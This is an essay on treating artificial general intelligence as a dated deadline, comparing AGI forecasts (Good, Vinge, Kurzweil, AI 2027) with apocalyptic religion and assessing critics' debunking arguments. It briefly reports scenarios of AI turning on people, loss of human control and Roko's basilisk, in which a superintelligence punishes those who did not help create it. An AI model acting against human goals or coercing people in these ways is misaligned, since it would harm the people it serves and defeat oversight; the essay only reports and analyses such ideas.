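# Artificial General Intelligence as a Deadline: The Quasi-Religious Framing and Its Critics

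## What the deadline framing is and how it arose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though researchers have never agreed on a single definition. Many people who build, fund or fear AI talk about AGI as an event that will arrive, perhaps within a few years, and completely change life. The deadline framing is this habit of speaking of AGI as one event with an expected date, before which people must prepare or act.

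Treating AGI as a deadline has drawn comparisons with religion. In 2025 the journalist Will Douglas Heaven compared talk of AGI to talk of the Second Coming in MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?*, and argued that the idea of AGI has a lot in common with a conspiracy theory. Others reply that forecasting a technology is ordinary work, and that a forecast that sounds like prophecy can still be right.

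Current forecasts place AGI in the near future. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*). In November 2026, Croxton wrote for a defence news site that superintelligent AI may come as soon as the following year (2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). As of December 2026, programmers widely use AI agents that write and run code, but AI companies have not yet fully automated their own research. Todd scored earlier forecasts and found that AI had advanced over the past year and a half faster than almost everyone expected (2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

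### The vocabulary

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines AGI in a way close to common usage, as AI that can match or exceed human ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people at virtually every cognitive task. Headlines mix up the two, but a forecaster can expect AGI soon and superintelligence much later or never.

An intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI, would be one way to get from AGI to superintelligence quickly. The singularity is the predicted point after which humans can no longer understand or control machine intelligence.

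A timeline, in this field, is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, and properly it is a probability distribution over dates. People who quote a timeline usually quote one number from it, and it matters which. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 44% over later decades and "never". The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2027. The median date, by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having happened, falls in 2029, because the running total is 44% at the end of 2028 and 56% a year later. So the same person can truthfully name 2027 or 2029, while thinking there is only one chance in five that AGI arrives in 2027 itself. (These numbers are invented, but many real timelines have this lopsided shape, since the present cuts them off on one side and nothing cuts them off on the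 other.)

### Three claims in one

The statement "AGI will be here by 2030 and it will change everything" contains three claims. It implies that a single threshold separates a world without AGI from a world with it. It also says that this threshold will be crossed by 2030, and that the change will be total, so that work, science, government and perhaps human survival all depend on the same event.

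People hold these claims in different combinations. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that "there will be a before and an after", which describes a threshold and a vast change but gives no date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time" and doubted that people would agree even on the year. He has still continued to predict that AGI will massively increase prosperity. An objection to one claim therefore need not refute the others. For example, if AI overtakes people at one task after another over fifteen years, there is no arrival point, but the world may still end up unrecognisable.

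Retelling a forecast tends to distort the date most. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now writes AI forecasts, called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027" and said it might take until 2028 or 2029. In his introduction, Patel says Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year. That is probably close to Kokotajlo's view, since he thinks progress would speed up a lot once AI does the research, but it omits the range of dates and the distinction between automated research and what might follow from it.

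The other guest, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both regard that gap as fairly modest, and both think society needs a plan in either case.

### From a predicted date to a deadline

A predicted date is a deadline when acting before it changes how things turn out and acting afterwards is too late. A flood forecast sets a deadline because a farmer has only until the water arrives to move the cattle. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second, but the date isn't a deadline because nobody has to finish anything before it.

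An AGI forecast becomes a deadline when speakers also believe that choices made before AGI affect whether it goes well, and that mistakes will be hard or impossible to repair once it exists. Neither belief follows from the forecast. A person could expect AGI in 2029 without treating that date as a deadline, if they think companies and governments will fix problems as they appear, as they have with most technologies.

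For someone who accepts both premises, the deadline generally falls earlier than the median date. In the invented timeline, a government that will accept no more than a 10% risk of being unprepared has to be ready by early 2027, when the running total passes 10%, even though the median date is two years later. A forecaster can therefore speak urgently about next year without believing that AGI will probably arrive then. Listeners who miss this step think the prediction failed when the year passes without AGI.

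The flood comparison is also inexact because farmers do not cause the flood, whereas some of the people who hear AGI forecasts are building AGI, and their reaction can change the date. A company that believes a rival is two years away may speed up its own work. OpenAI anticipated this problem. *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes a clause in the company's Charter about assisting other organisations with safety instead of racing them in "late-stage AGI development". Applying the clause requires someone to judge that the late stage has begun.

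### From Good to Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good had described most of the elements of the deadline framing by the end of the 1950s. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that once people had built a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. It might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

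The better-known version is Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would make the first such machine the last invention people need ever make.

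"Unquestionably" is too strong. The process runs away only if each improvement adds more to the machines' design ability than the next improvement requires, and the definition does not guarantee that. Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagree over a version of this point, namely whether AI systems with a fixed stock of computing hardware could keep improving AI research through many rounds before the gains run out.

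Good also attached a date, judging it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, and other early forecasts missed too. Good's practical conclusion would surprise many people who use the argument today. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, so the argument was urgent from the start, but as a reason to build. Good also used religious language, half-jokingly, in expecting that "Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image".

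The use of "singularity" in this subject goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who talked of technological progress approaching some "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, tied the word to superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he presented at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He listed four routes to the singularity: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. The first three depended largely on computer hardware, and he based his forecast mainly on the steady rate at which hardware had improved for decades.

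Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, as the critic Charles Platt had pointed out. To avoid a date that kept moving, he named specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." That range has about four years left. He also said he could be proved wrong if single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, because hardware might then level off well short of the brain and the runaway would never start.

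In the same essay, Vinge turned the date into a deadline. He begins the abstract by predicting that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era will end shortly after. He then asks whether "events can be guided so that we may survive", and the subtitle is "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, competition made it unstoppable, but that people could still set the initial conditions if they acted beforehand.

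The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the dates famous. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power to predict human-level machine intelligence in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Kurzweil has kept to these dates, which were easier to remember and repeat than Good's probability or Vinge's range. They leave sixteen years between human-level machines and the singularity, much longer than many forecasters now expect.

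### How AGI got its name and its companies

Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities, at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while MIT Technology Review dates it to 2007. Years later, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the term in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. Gubrud used it for systems that could replace human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation.

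Legg told Heaven that he had no especially clear definition of the phrase and was thinking of AGI "more as a field of study, rather than an artifact". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly told Scientific American that researchers took up the term because they felt that colleagues had narrowed AI to single tasks such as chess and lost sight of the original goal. Asking when AGI will arrive makes sense only once the term refers to something that somebody is going to build, rather than to a field of study.

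Companies turned AGI into a deadline. Legg brought the term with him to DeepMind, which he founded in 2010 with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Goertzel thinks DeepMind was the first mainstream company to talk about AGI, though only occasionally, and Legg remembers a good deal of eye-rolling at conferences. OpenAI's founders went further in 2015 and made AGI the purpose of the organisation. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work, and gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Charter therefore had a threshold and a change that would reach everyone, but no date, and OpenAI wrote there that the timeline "remains uncertain". Its executives and their competitors have since supplied dates, and by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI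 within five years.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known dated scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record in forecasting competitions; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a story. *AI 2027* draws on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

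*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. In mid-2025 its AI agents are clumsy and unreliable. OpenBrain then concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without it. China pools its leading researchers in one national project. In January 2027 a new model triples the pace of algorithmic progress, and over that year the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. *AI 2027* estimates that this last stretch could plausibly go up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

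*Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025) summarises the rest of the scenario, in which AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, both countries cut corners on safety, and machines run most of the economy by about 2029. If the AI's goals conflict with human ones, it could turn on people as early as 2030. Otherwise, power concentrates among a few technology executives and American officials. The scenario has two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown".

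The title of AI 2027 misled many readers about the date. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 before publication, and his co-authors' medians were later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website saying they did not know exactly when AGI would be built, and they have revised their forecasts since.

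They also presented the scenario as a prediction and denied that it was "a recommendation or exhortation". The sequel, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026), is openly a recommendation. It describes a world in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted decisively to delay it until 2040. In that story, 2030 is a deadline that the governments meet.

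## The comparison with apocalyptic religion, feature by feature

Eschatology is teaching about the end of the present world and what follows it. Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international relations at Georgia Tech, thinks that talk of AGI has become a version of it. His *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) retells the AGI story as if it were scripture. In this retelling, a godlike machine arises in 2027, jobs vanish and states fight desperate wars. The faithful upload their minds to the machine and live forever, while everyone left behind suffers a robot apocalypse.

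This is a composite. The year and the rivalry between states come from *AI 2027*, while the uploading comes from an older group of writers that includes Kurzweil. The comparison is also weak if it rests only on vocabulary, because people borrow religious words for all sorts of things.

The stronger criticism is about the story AGI believers tell. In Jewish and Christian writing about the end times, the present age is broken, it will soon end in a single event, and the age after it will be different in every respect. The deadline framing makes nearly the same claims, with a threshold, a near date and a total change. A critic can therefore argue that AGI believers took these claims from a culture that had told this story for two thousand years, and put a machine in God's place, rather than drawing them from evidence about computers. If so, the story would feel convincing whether or not the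 evidence supported it.

Lindsay shows that people can use the apocalyptic plot to argue for opposite policies. In Christian tradition, the katechon is a figure that holds back the end times. Lindsay describes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wants an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, as looking for a katechon in regulation. By contrast, the investor Peter Thiel thinks that fear of AI and climate change is preparing the way for a global tyranny, and has named Yudkowsky as a candidate for the Antichrist.

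Lindsay's argument from logic is less convincing. He thinks AGI stories contradict themselves, and a contradiction lets a person derive any conclusion. His examples come from a book on AI by Henry Kissinger and three co-authors, who call AI both a "key determinant of order" and a "destabilizing force". But a technology can be both, as nuclear weapons arguably are. They also predict that humanity will either lose control or fall under a single victor, but it isn't contradictory to predict that one of two things will happen.

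Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, because he thinks computers cannot care about anything or make real commitments. That argument does not depend on the comparison with religion.

### Cohn's five marks

The historian Norman Cohn (1915–2007) left a checklist that makes the comparison easier to test. CDAMM's *Norman Cohn*, an entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, covers his life and work. Cohn interrogated SS men after the Second World War and came to think that many of the crimes of totalitarian regimes would not have happened without ideological fanaticism. In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), he traced heretical and revolutionary movements across northern and central Europe from the eleventh to the sixteenth century. He also argued that Nazism and Stalinism shared fantasies with these movements, so he did not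 think a belief had to mention God to resemble them.

Millenarianism is belief in an imminent, total and collective transformation of the world. Cohn defined it by five features of the salvation that believers expect.

| Mark | What Cohn meant | Talk of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Collective | The faithful enjoy salvation as a group | Partly fits |
| Earthly | It happens on this earth and not in a heaven elsewhere | Fits |
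| Imminent | It comes both soon and suddenly | Fits |
| Total | It brings perfection, and not just improvement | Partly fits |
| Miraculous | Supernatural agencies bring it about, or help to | Fails |

Earthliness is the easiest feature to judge. In a passage that Lindsay quotes, Hassabis expects AGI to help with "curing terrible diseases, much healthier and longer lifespans" and new sources of energy. He then expects people to colonise the galaxy, which is beyond the earth but still in the physical universe. Writers who expect to live forever as software come closer to describing a heaven, but that software would still need physical hardware.

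Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, fits the imminent mark well. He said in January 2025 that AGI was coming "very, very soon", according to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*. *AI 2027* adds suddenness, since its decisive stretch takes only about a year. Some speakers expect AGI soon but not suddenly. Altman has written that "the takeoff has started", but also that it is so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". The framing's good fit with this mark is partly circular, because the deadline framing consists of talk about a near date. Erdil, whose median for automated AI research is 2040, fits much less well.

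The collective mark fits only partly, because Cohn's movements reserved salvation for the faithful. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, hopes for "the lifting of billions of people out of poverty", and those billions need not believe anything about AI. The feared outcome does not separate believers from others either. Yudkowsky expects that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Cohn also thought that many millenarian movements wanted to purify the world by destroying a group of people they imagined as agents of evil. AGI forecasts have no such group. The nearest equivalent is Thiel's candidates for the Antichrist, whom he picked from among people who want to restrain technology or industry.

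Altman comes close to meeting the criterion that salvation be total when he writes that with abundant intelligence and energy "we can theoretically have anything else". But he makes this conditional on good governance, and Amodei predicts the defeat of "most diseases" if everything goes right. Both describe a vast improvement that could still go wrong, not perfection. People who expect extinction predict a total change without salvation, so a list of the features of salvation covers only half of what AGI believers say.

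The remaining mark is the miraculous. In one version of the checklist, Cohn required agencies that believers consciously regard as supernatural, and data centres plainly do not qualify. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, told a reporter for Associated Press' *AI Apocalypse?* (2025) that AI "really is godlike", and Altman has called his company's technology a "magic intelligence in the sky", but neither of them thinks that anything supernatural is involved.

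How much this failure matters depends on the definition of millenarianism. Many scholars now call a movement millenarian if it expects imminent, total, ultimate, this-worldly and collective salvation, and they do not require a supernatural element. The hopeful kind of AGI talk comes close to meeting that definition, though it still promises paradise to too many people and makes it too conditional. Reviewers of Cohn's work objected to his psychoanalytic speculation about why people joined such movements, and he later decided that psychoanalysis could not explain social phenomena. Because his checklist describes what people believe, that objection does not apply to it, but the checklist also cannot show why anyone believes in AGI.

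### The old plot with technology in God's place

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci tried to show that the resemblance is more than a coincidence. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it. He found all three in popular science books about robots and AI.

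Geraci's main sources were two books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and two by Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near*. He compared them with the Book of Revelation, Paul's letters and Jewish apocalypses such as 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. For his later book, *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online game Second Life.

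In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) compares Moravec's and Kurzweil's books with ancient apocalyptic texts. Moravec and Kurzweil prize the mind and think the body limits it, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of death. In the ancient texts, God will soon defeat evil and give the righteous glorified bodies in a new kingdom. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, evolution continues through technology and will soon defeat biology. Human minds move into machines, where they can live forever, and with enough computing power they simulate the dead so closely that the copies count as the same people.

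The order of events is also similar. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before a new world replaces the old one. Moravec expects a "comfortable tribalism" first, which Geraci likens to the Garden of Eden, and later a universe in which mind no longer depends on biology.

These writers almost uniformly reject God. Geraci thinks they use themes of salvation to give their books cultural authority, and that the borrowed theology then shapes public debate and the case for funding robotics, whether or not the predictions are accurate. He argues that the hope of escaping into machines comes from culture as well as technology, partly because it is less prominent in Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist traditions allow natural and manufactured objects to be sacred. When Japanese factories brought in early industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and the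 roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. Comparing cultures is the right way to test Geraci's claim, though one country is weak evidence.

Other scholars have faulted the account for what it omits. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) presents four papers from a 2018 conference on AI and apocalypse in Bedford, England. The conference met on land that the Panacea Society, a small religious community, had believed to be the original Garden of Eden. One of the papers, by Syed Mustafa Ali, criticises Geraci for ignoring race and colonialism, and Geraci and Robinson welcome the criticism.

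A bigger problem here is that Geraci's parallels fit Kurzweil much better than they fit most people who now put dates on AGI. Kurzweil told the Associated Press that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold, and eventually said yes when asked whether AI was his religion. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns against uncontrolled AI, said the scientific case for theories like Kurzweil's was "in no way stronger than the case for a religious afterlife". Kokotajlo and Erdil argue about computing hardware and the pace of automated research, not about escaping the body.

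Geraci said in the same story that the language had barely changed since he began studying it in the early 2000s, and added, "What was once very weird is kind of everywhere." He is right about how far it has spread, but predictions that an enormous change will come soon have spread much further than predictions of new bodies and the resurrection of the dead, which were the most distinctively religious parts of what he found.

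### Hope, dread and the call to act

Geraci worked largely from books, while Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, has watched people discuss these ideas. She attended a two-day conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. About sixty people came, most of them young white men studying philosophy, science or engineering. One speaker told them they had an urgent duty to end suffering and should do more than write journal articles.

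Singler also read LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking that Yudkowsky founded. In the forum's 2016 survey, 84% of those who answered the question about religion held no religious views. Yet one idea from the forum closely resembles divine judgment. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence, built to do as much good as possible, would have a reason to punish people who had known it might exist and had not helped to create it. It might punish even the dead, by simulating them. Other members said they had heard something similar in Sunday school. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused some readers "actual psychological damage".

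Unlike the mainstream forecasts, the argument now called "Roko's basilisk" includes guilt and a punishment that depends on what each person did before the deadline. But one forum member proposed it and the forum's founder suppressed it, so it is a poor guide to what AGI forecasters believe.

Singler found anxiety at the root of both the hope and the despair. She also thinks that asking only whether such predictions come true misses their point, because a prophet describes what is wrong with people now and tells them what to do about it. This applies well to the deadline framing, where a date matters because people are supposed to act before it. That doesn't make the framing religious, though, since flood warnings are also meant to get people to act.

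Singler and the psychologist of religion Fraser Watts make a broader claim in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They call AI a millenarian project because its ultimate goal "always seems to be in the future", and they compare it with groups awaiting the second coming of Christ, which have flourished in times of stress by promising a solution from outside. Geraci (2024), in *Religion among Robots*, dates predictions of imminent human-level AI back to the mid-twentieth century. But every unfinished project has its goal in the future, as powered flight did until 1903. The promise of rescue from outside is a better reason for the label, and it applies to people who expect AGI to solve problems they have given up on solving themselves.

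During her fieldwork at the conference, Singler suggested that the group's search for an ultimate ground of ethics sounded like talk about a deity, and the members firmly denied it. She still concluded that transhumanists draw on religious language, perhaps unconsciously. She may be right, but a claim about unconscious borrowing is hard to test if denials do not count against it, and much of this literature has the same weakness.

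### AGI as a conspiracy theory

Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, sees three features that AGI shares with conspiracy theories. The idea is flexible enough to survive disappointment, it promises a better future to people who uncover hidden truths, and it offers salvation from the horrors of this world. He also compares people who predict the date of AGI to numerologists counting down to the end of days.

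The comparison with Cohn's checklist has already covered the promise of salvation. The charge of flexibility concerns what forecasters do when a date passes, and only their record can settle it. The charge of hidden truth is harder to assess. *AI 2027* sets out its reasoning and invites criticism, and anyone can see how well current AI systems write code. But AI companies test models before releasing them, so when an employee says that outsiders have no idea what is coming, outsiders cannot check the claim.

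Heaven concedes that the analogy is imperfect. Conspiracy theories normally explain events by a secret plot, but the companies that want to build AGI say so publicly. The numerology comparison has a similar limit. A numerologist finds dates in numbers unrelated to the event, such as those assigned to the letters of a name, whereas a forecaster who extrapolates from the length of tasks that AI can complete is at least measuring AI, though the extrapolation may still be wrong.

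### How insiders talk

Some of the religious vocabulary came from inside OpenAI. Sutskever led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office while he was chief scientist, according to Tech Policy Press. The journalist Karen Hao reported another episode in her book on OpenAI. According to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Slashdot, Sutskever began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", and a puzzled researcher interrupted him. Sutskever explained that OpenAI would definitely build a bunker before it released AGI, and that going in would be optional.

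The same researcher told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group that believed building AGI would bring about a rapture. "Literally a rapture," the researcher added (quoted in Hetzner, 2025). Some Protestants teach that in the rapture, God will take believers up to heaven as the end times begin.

The remark is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it comes from one unnamed colleague describing what other people believed. Two more sources confirmed to Hao that Sutskever often mentioned a bunker, but he wanted one because he expected governments to covet the technology and thought its core scientists would need protection. Those are worldly concerns, whereas people who expect God to lift them out of danger would not need a bunker.

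Some of the sharpest religious comparisons come from people inside the industry who dislike the tone. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained on a podcast that people who want to build "this one true AI" seem almost to believe they are making a god. Tegmark told the Associated Press that the heads of the four big American AI companies were "modern-day prophets", each preaching that AI was so dangerous that only he could be trusted to build it.

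Amodei has twice objected to religious talk about AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, he complained about public figures who describe the world after AGI as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He thought it dangerous to see practical technological goals in essentially religious terms. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks, he warned against thinking about them in a quasi-religious way. The Associated Press quoted the earlier essay in a collection of remarks about AI and religion but did not mention that the essay criticises such talk.

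Amodei's objection to the prophetic tone does not clear him of everything the critics allege. He avoids the term AGI, preferring "powerful AI", but he still gave a prophet's timetable when he described a world in which most diseases might be defeated over five to ten years. The two essays do show that at least one of the people making very large predictions has noticed the resemblance to religion and regards it as a fault to correct.

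### The charge of idolatry

Some religious writers are less concerned with prophecy than with worship. In January 2025 two Vatican offices, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, published a note on AI called *Antiqua et Nova*. They mentioned some scientists' and futurists' hopes for AGI, and warned that putting a human creation in God's place is idolatry. They said AI may be more seductive than older idols because it at least appears to speak, while the idols in the Psalms have mouths but cannot. They added that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity, and would end up enslaved to what they had made.

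The charge of idolatry does not depend on when AGI is expected. It might apply to someone who consults a chatbot today as a higher authority, but not to someone who expects AGI in 2029 and dreads it. It also becomes more pressing as AI improves, while the comparison with failed prophets becomes less so. The full charge depends on the belief that worship belongs to God alone, but part of it holds without that belief.

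*ASI as the New God* (Uyar, 2024) makes a secular version of the argument. Uyar points out that nobody checks a one-dollar calculator's multiplication, because people take its answers in that small domain to be infallible. A superintelligence that was right often enough could earn the same trust in every domain, even if it was not infallible. People might then stop questioning its decisions and slip into what Uyar calls a "technocratic theocracy".

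Tegmark likewise condemns "the pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God". He objects because he thinks it could succeed. Someone can therefore fully accept the religious comparison and still think AGI is close.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An apocalypse in the strict sense (from the Greek *apokalypsis*, "revelation") is a text that reports a divine revelation. Nobody claims to have received the date of AGI that way. Readers can check whether the trends behind *AI 2027* have continued, but they have to trust the visionary in 4 Ezra. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci grants that Kurzweil and Moravec point to measurable progress, which is "at least more promising" than trusting a vision in the night.

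He still doubted the forecast. In 2018, he wrote that no exponential trend can continue forever, and that the leap from the technology of the time to godlike machines was larger than its supporters admitted. Kurzweil's team at Google was then working on suggesting replies to emails. AI agents now write and run software, so the remaining gap is much smaller than it was in 2018. The warning about exponential trends still applies, but it is an ordinary objection to a forecast and doesn't depend on the comparison with religion.

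In the apocalyptic texts, God has ordained the end and people cannot bargain over it. With no God to ordain the end, some of the writers Geraci studied appealed to the laws of nature instead. One of them, Hugo de Garis, suggested that the rise of supremely intelligent machines might be inherent in physics. In the later scenarios, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, the outcome is not inevitable and depends on what people decide.

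The clearest difference between the forecasters and the prophets is that the forecasters give probabilities. Erdil and Kokotajlo put very different odds on an early intelligence explosion, and neither treats the other as a heretic. Lindsay would call such figures an illusion of precision, and a number can be just a guess, but when forecasters publish their numbers in advance, other people can check later who was overconfident, as Todd has begun to do. This defence doesn't cover people who give no numbers, such as Son, whose "very, very soon" has no probability attached and no date by which it would be wrong.

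## Whether motives of faith or profit count against the forecast

Many critics of the deadline framing explain why people believe that AGI is close, and then treat the explanation as a reason to think it isn't. This is a debunking argument, an argument that a belief is unreliable because of its causes. The usual reply is that it commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim's truth by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream was not evidence for the structure, but experiments have shown that the molecule is a ring.

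The reply is right but incomplete. Most people who hear an AGI forecast cannot check it and have to rely on the forecaster, so it matters a lot to them why the forecaster believes it. Suppose a smoke alarm rings all day, whether or not there is a fire. The ringing gives the household no evidence either way about whether the house is burning. Similarly, a successful debunking argument removes the forecaster's word as evidence and leaves listeners with whatever they would have believed without it. To conclude that AGI is probably not coming soon, a critic still needs an argument about how likely that was without the forecast.

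### The argument from faith

1. Belief in the arrival of AGI meets a need for meaning, for importance or for rescue from death.
2. People who believe something because it meets such a need would believe it whether or not it was true.
3. Therefore AGI probably won't arrive when they say it will.

In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer attributes the excitement about AI to widespread dissatisfaction with modern life and to a natural tendency to assume that one's own time is the most important. He calls the hunger for deliverance through AI "fundamentally emotional, not intellectual". Dissatisfaction cannot easily explain why anyone would expect extinction, since that belief isn't comforting. The assumption about one's own time explains it better, because the last generation of humans would be an important one.

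deBoer's best evidence is an aside by Scott Alexander, who wrote the story in *AI 2027*. In an otherwise careful article on screening embryos, Alexander asked whether people would still be growing old and getting diabetes in 2070. deBoer was struck by how much less rigorous the aside was than the rest of the article. But writers don't make their full case in an aside, and Alexander has argued for fast AI progress at length elsewhere. The rest of deBoer's evidence is about a handful of commentators and some angry people on Reddit, which is too little to show that forecasters in general would believe in AGI regardless of the evidence.

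In *The AI Apocalypse*, a Social Science Research Council essay, Thelot (2026) matches warnings about AI to the plot of religious end-times stories. Thelot infers from the resemblance that the warnings mainly reveal old, repressed anxieties, and that policymakers can therefore give them less weight.

That inference would rule out good warnings along with bad ones. Thelot's plot has a secular version, in which scientists work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the earth, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into one to practise deflecting it. A government cannot tell whether a hazard is real from a plot that fits both real and imaginary ones. Thelot objects to present harms from AI, including predictive policing and hiring software that excludes disabled applicants. There may be a good case for putting such harms ahead of predicted ones, but it would have to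 compare how likely and how bad each of them is.

A more careful version of the charge is that belief in the forecast rests on faith, whether or not the forecast is true. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, noted that some academics call belief in superintelligent machines "fideistic", or faith-based, and that such comparisons seem to be pejorative. The argument dates from 2012 and concerns events that would matter enormously, that nobody has seen and that are remote in time, with miracles as the standard example. A strict rationalist would accept such an event only on a proof from premises that are certain, and an empiricist only on strong evidence from observation. The academics argued that the singularity had neither, so its believers were relying on faith, but that it might still happen.

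The critics were right that nobody had a proof. They pointed out that human minds might be a more powerful kind of computer than any machine now imaginable, in which case AI would never match them. But this only makes human-level AI uncertain, as every engineering project is until it works. Vinge replied that pure reasoning is not much use outside mathematics, and that people planning for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He also readily admitted that some of the people involved had a degree of faith. He thought that entrepreneurs without any would fail less often, but that the world would lose some wonderful innovations.

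The complaint about missing observations was much stronger in 2012 than it is now. The critics' own milestone was a computer that could write a program from a simple function in standard mathematical notation. Vinge thought even the software of the time might manage it. AI agents now write far longer programs from instructions in plain English. Some people who believed the forecast in 2012 may well have done so on faith, but anyone can now examine the systems.

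In Heaven's article on AGI as a conspiracy theory, the AI researcher David Krueger answers the charge by saying that disbelief is the real article of faith. Disbelief can be comfortable, because it spares people from worrying about their jobs or their lives and protects the idea that human minds have something no machine could have. But Krueger's reply is also a debunking argument and has the same limit. If both sides believe what suits them, neither side's confidence is evidence that it is right.

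deBoer does have a reason for disbelief that isn't about motives. He thinks the best bet anyone can make is that tomorrow will be more or less like today. This is an excellent rule for tomorrow, but it gets worse the further ahead people apply it. Someone who followed it every day from 1900 would have been right almost every time and would have missed both aeroplanes and nuclear weapons.

### The argument from profit

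1. AI companies gain money, staff and influence by saying that AGI is near.
2. Companies say what brings them these things, whether or not it is true.
3. Therefore AGI is probably not near.

The most direct evidence comes from an unnamed executive in Heaven's article, who says that AGI must always be described as six months to a year away, because a more distant date would not attract recruits. If companies followed this rule, their dates would carry no information about when AGI will arrive, because the predicted wait would be the same every year.

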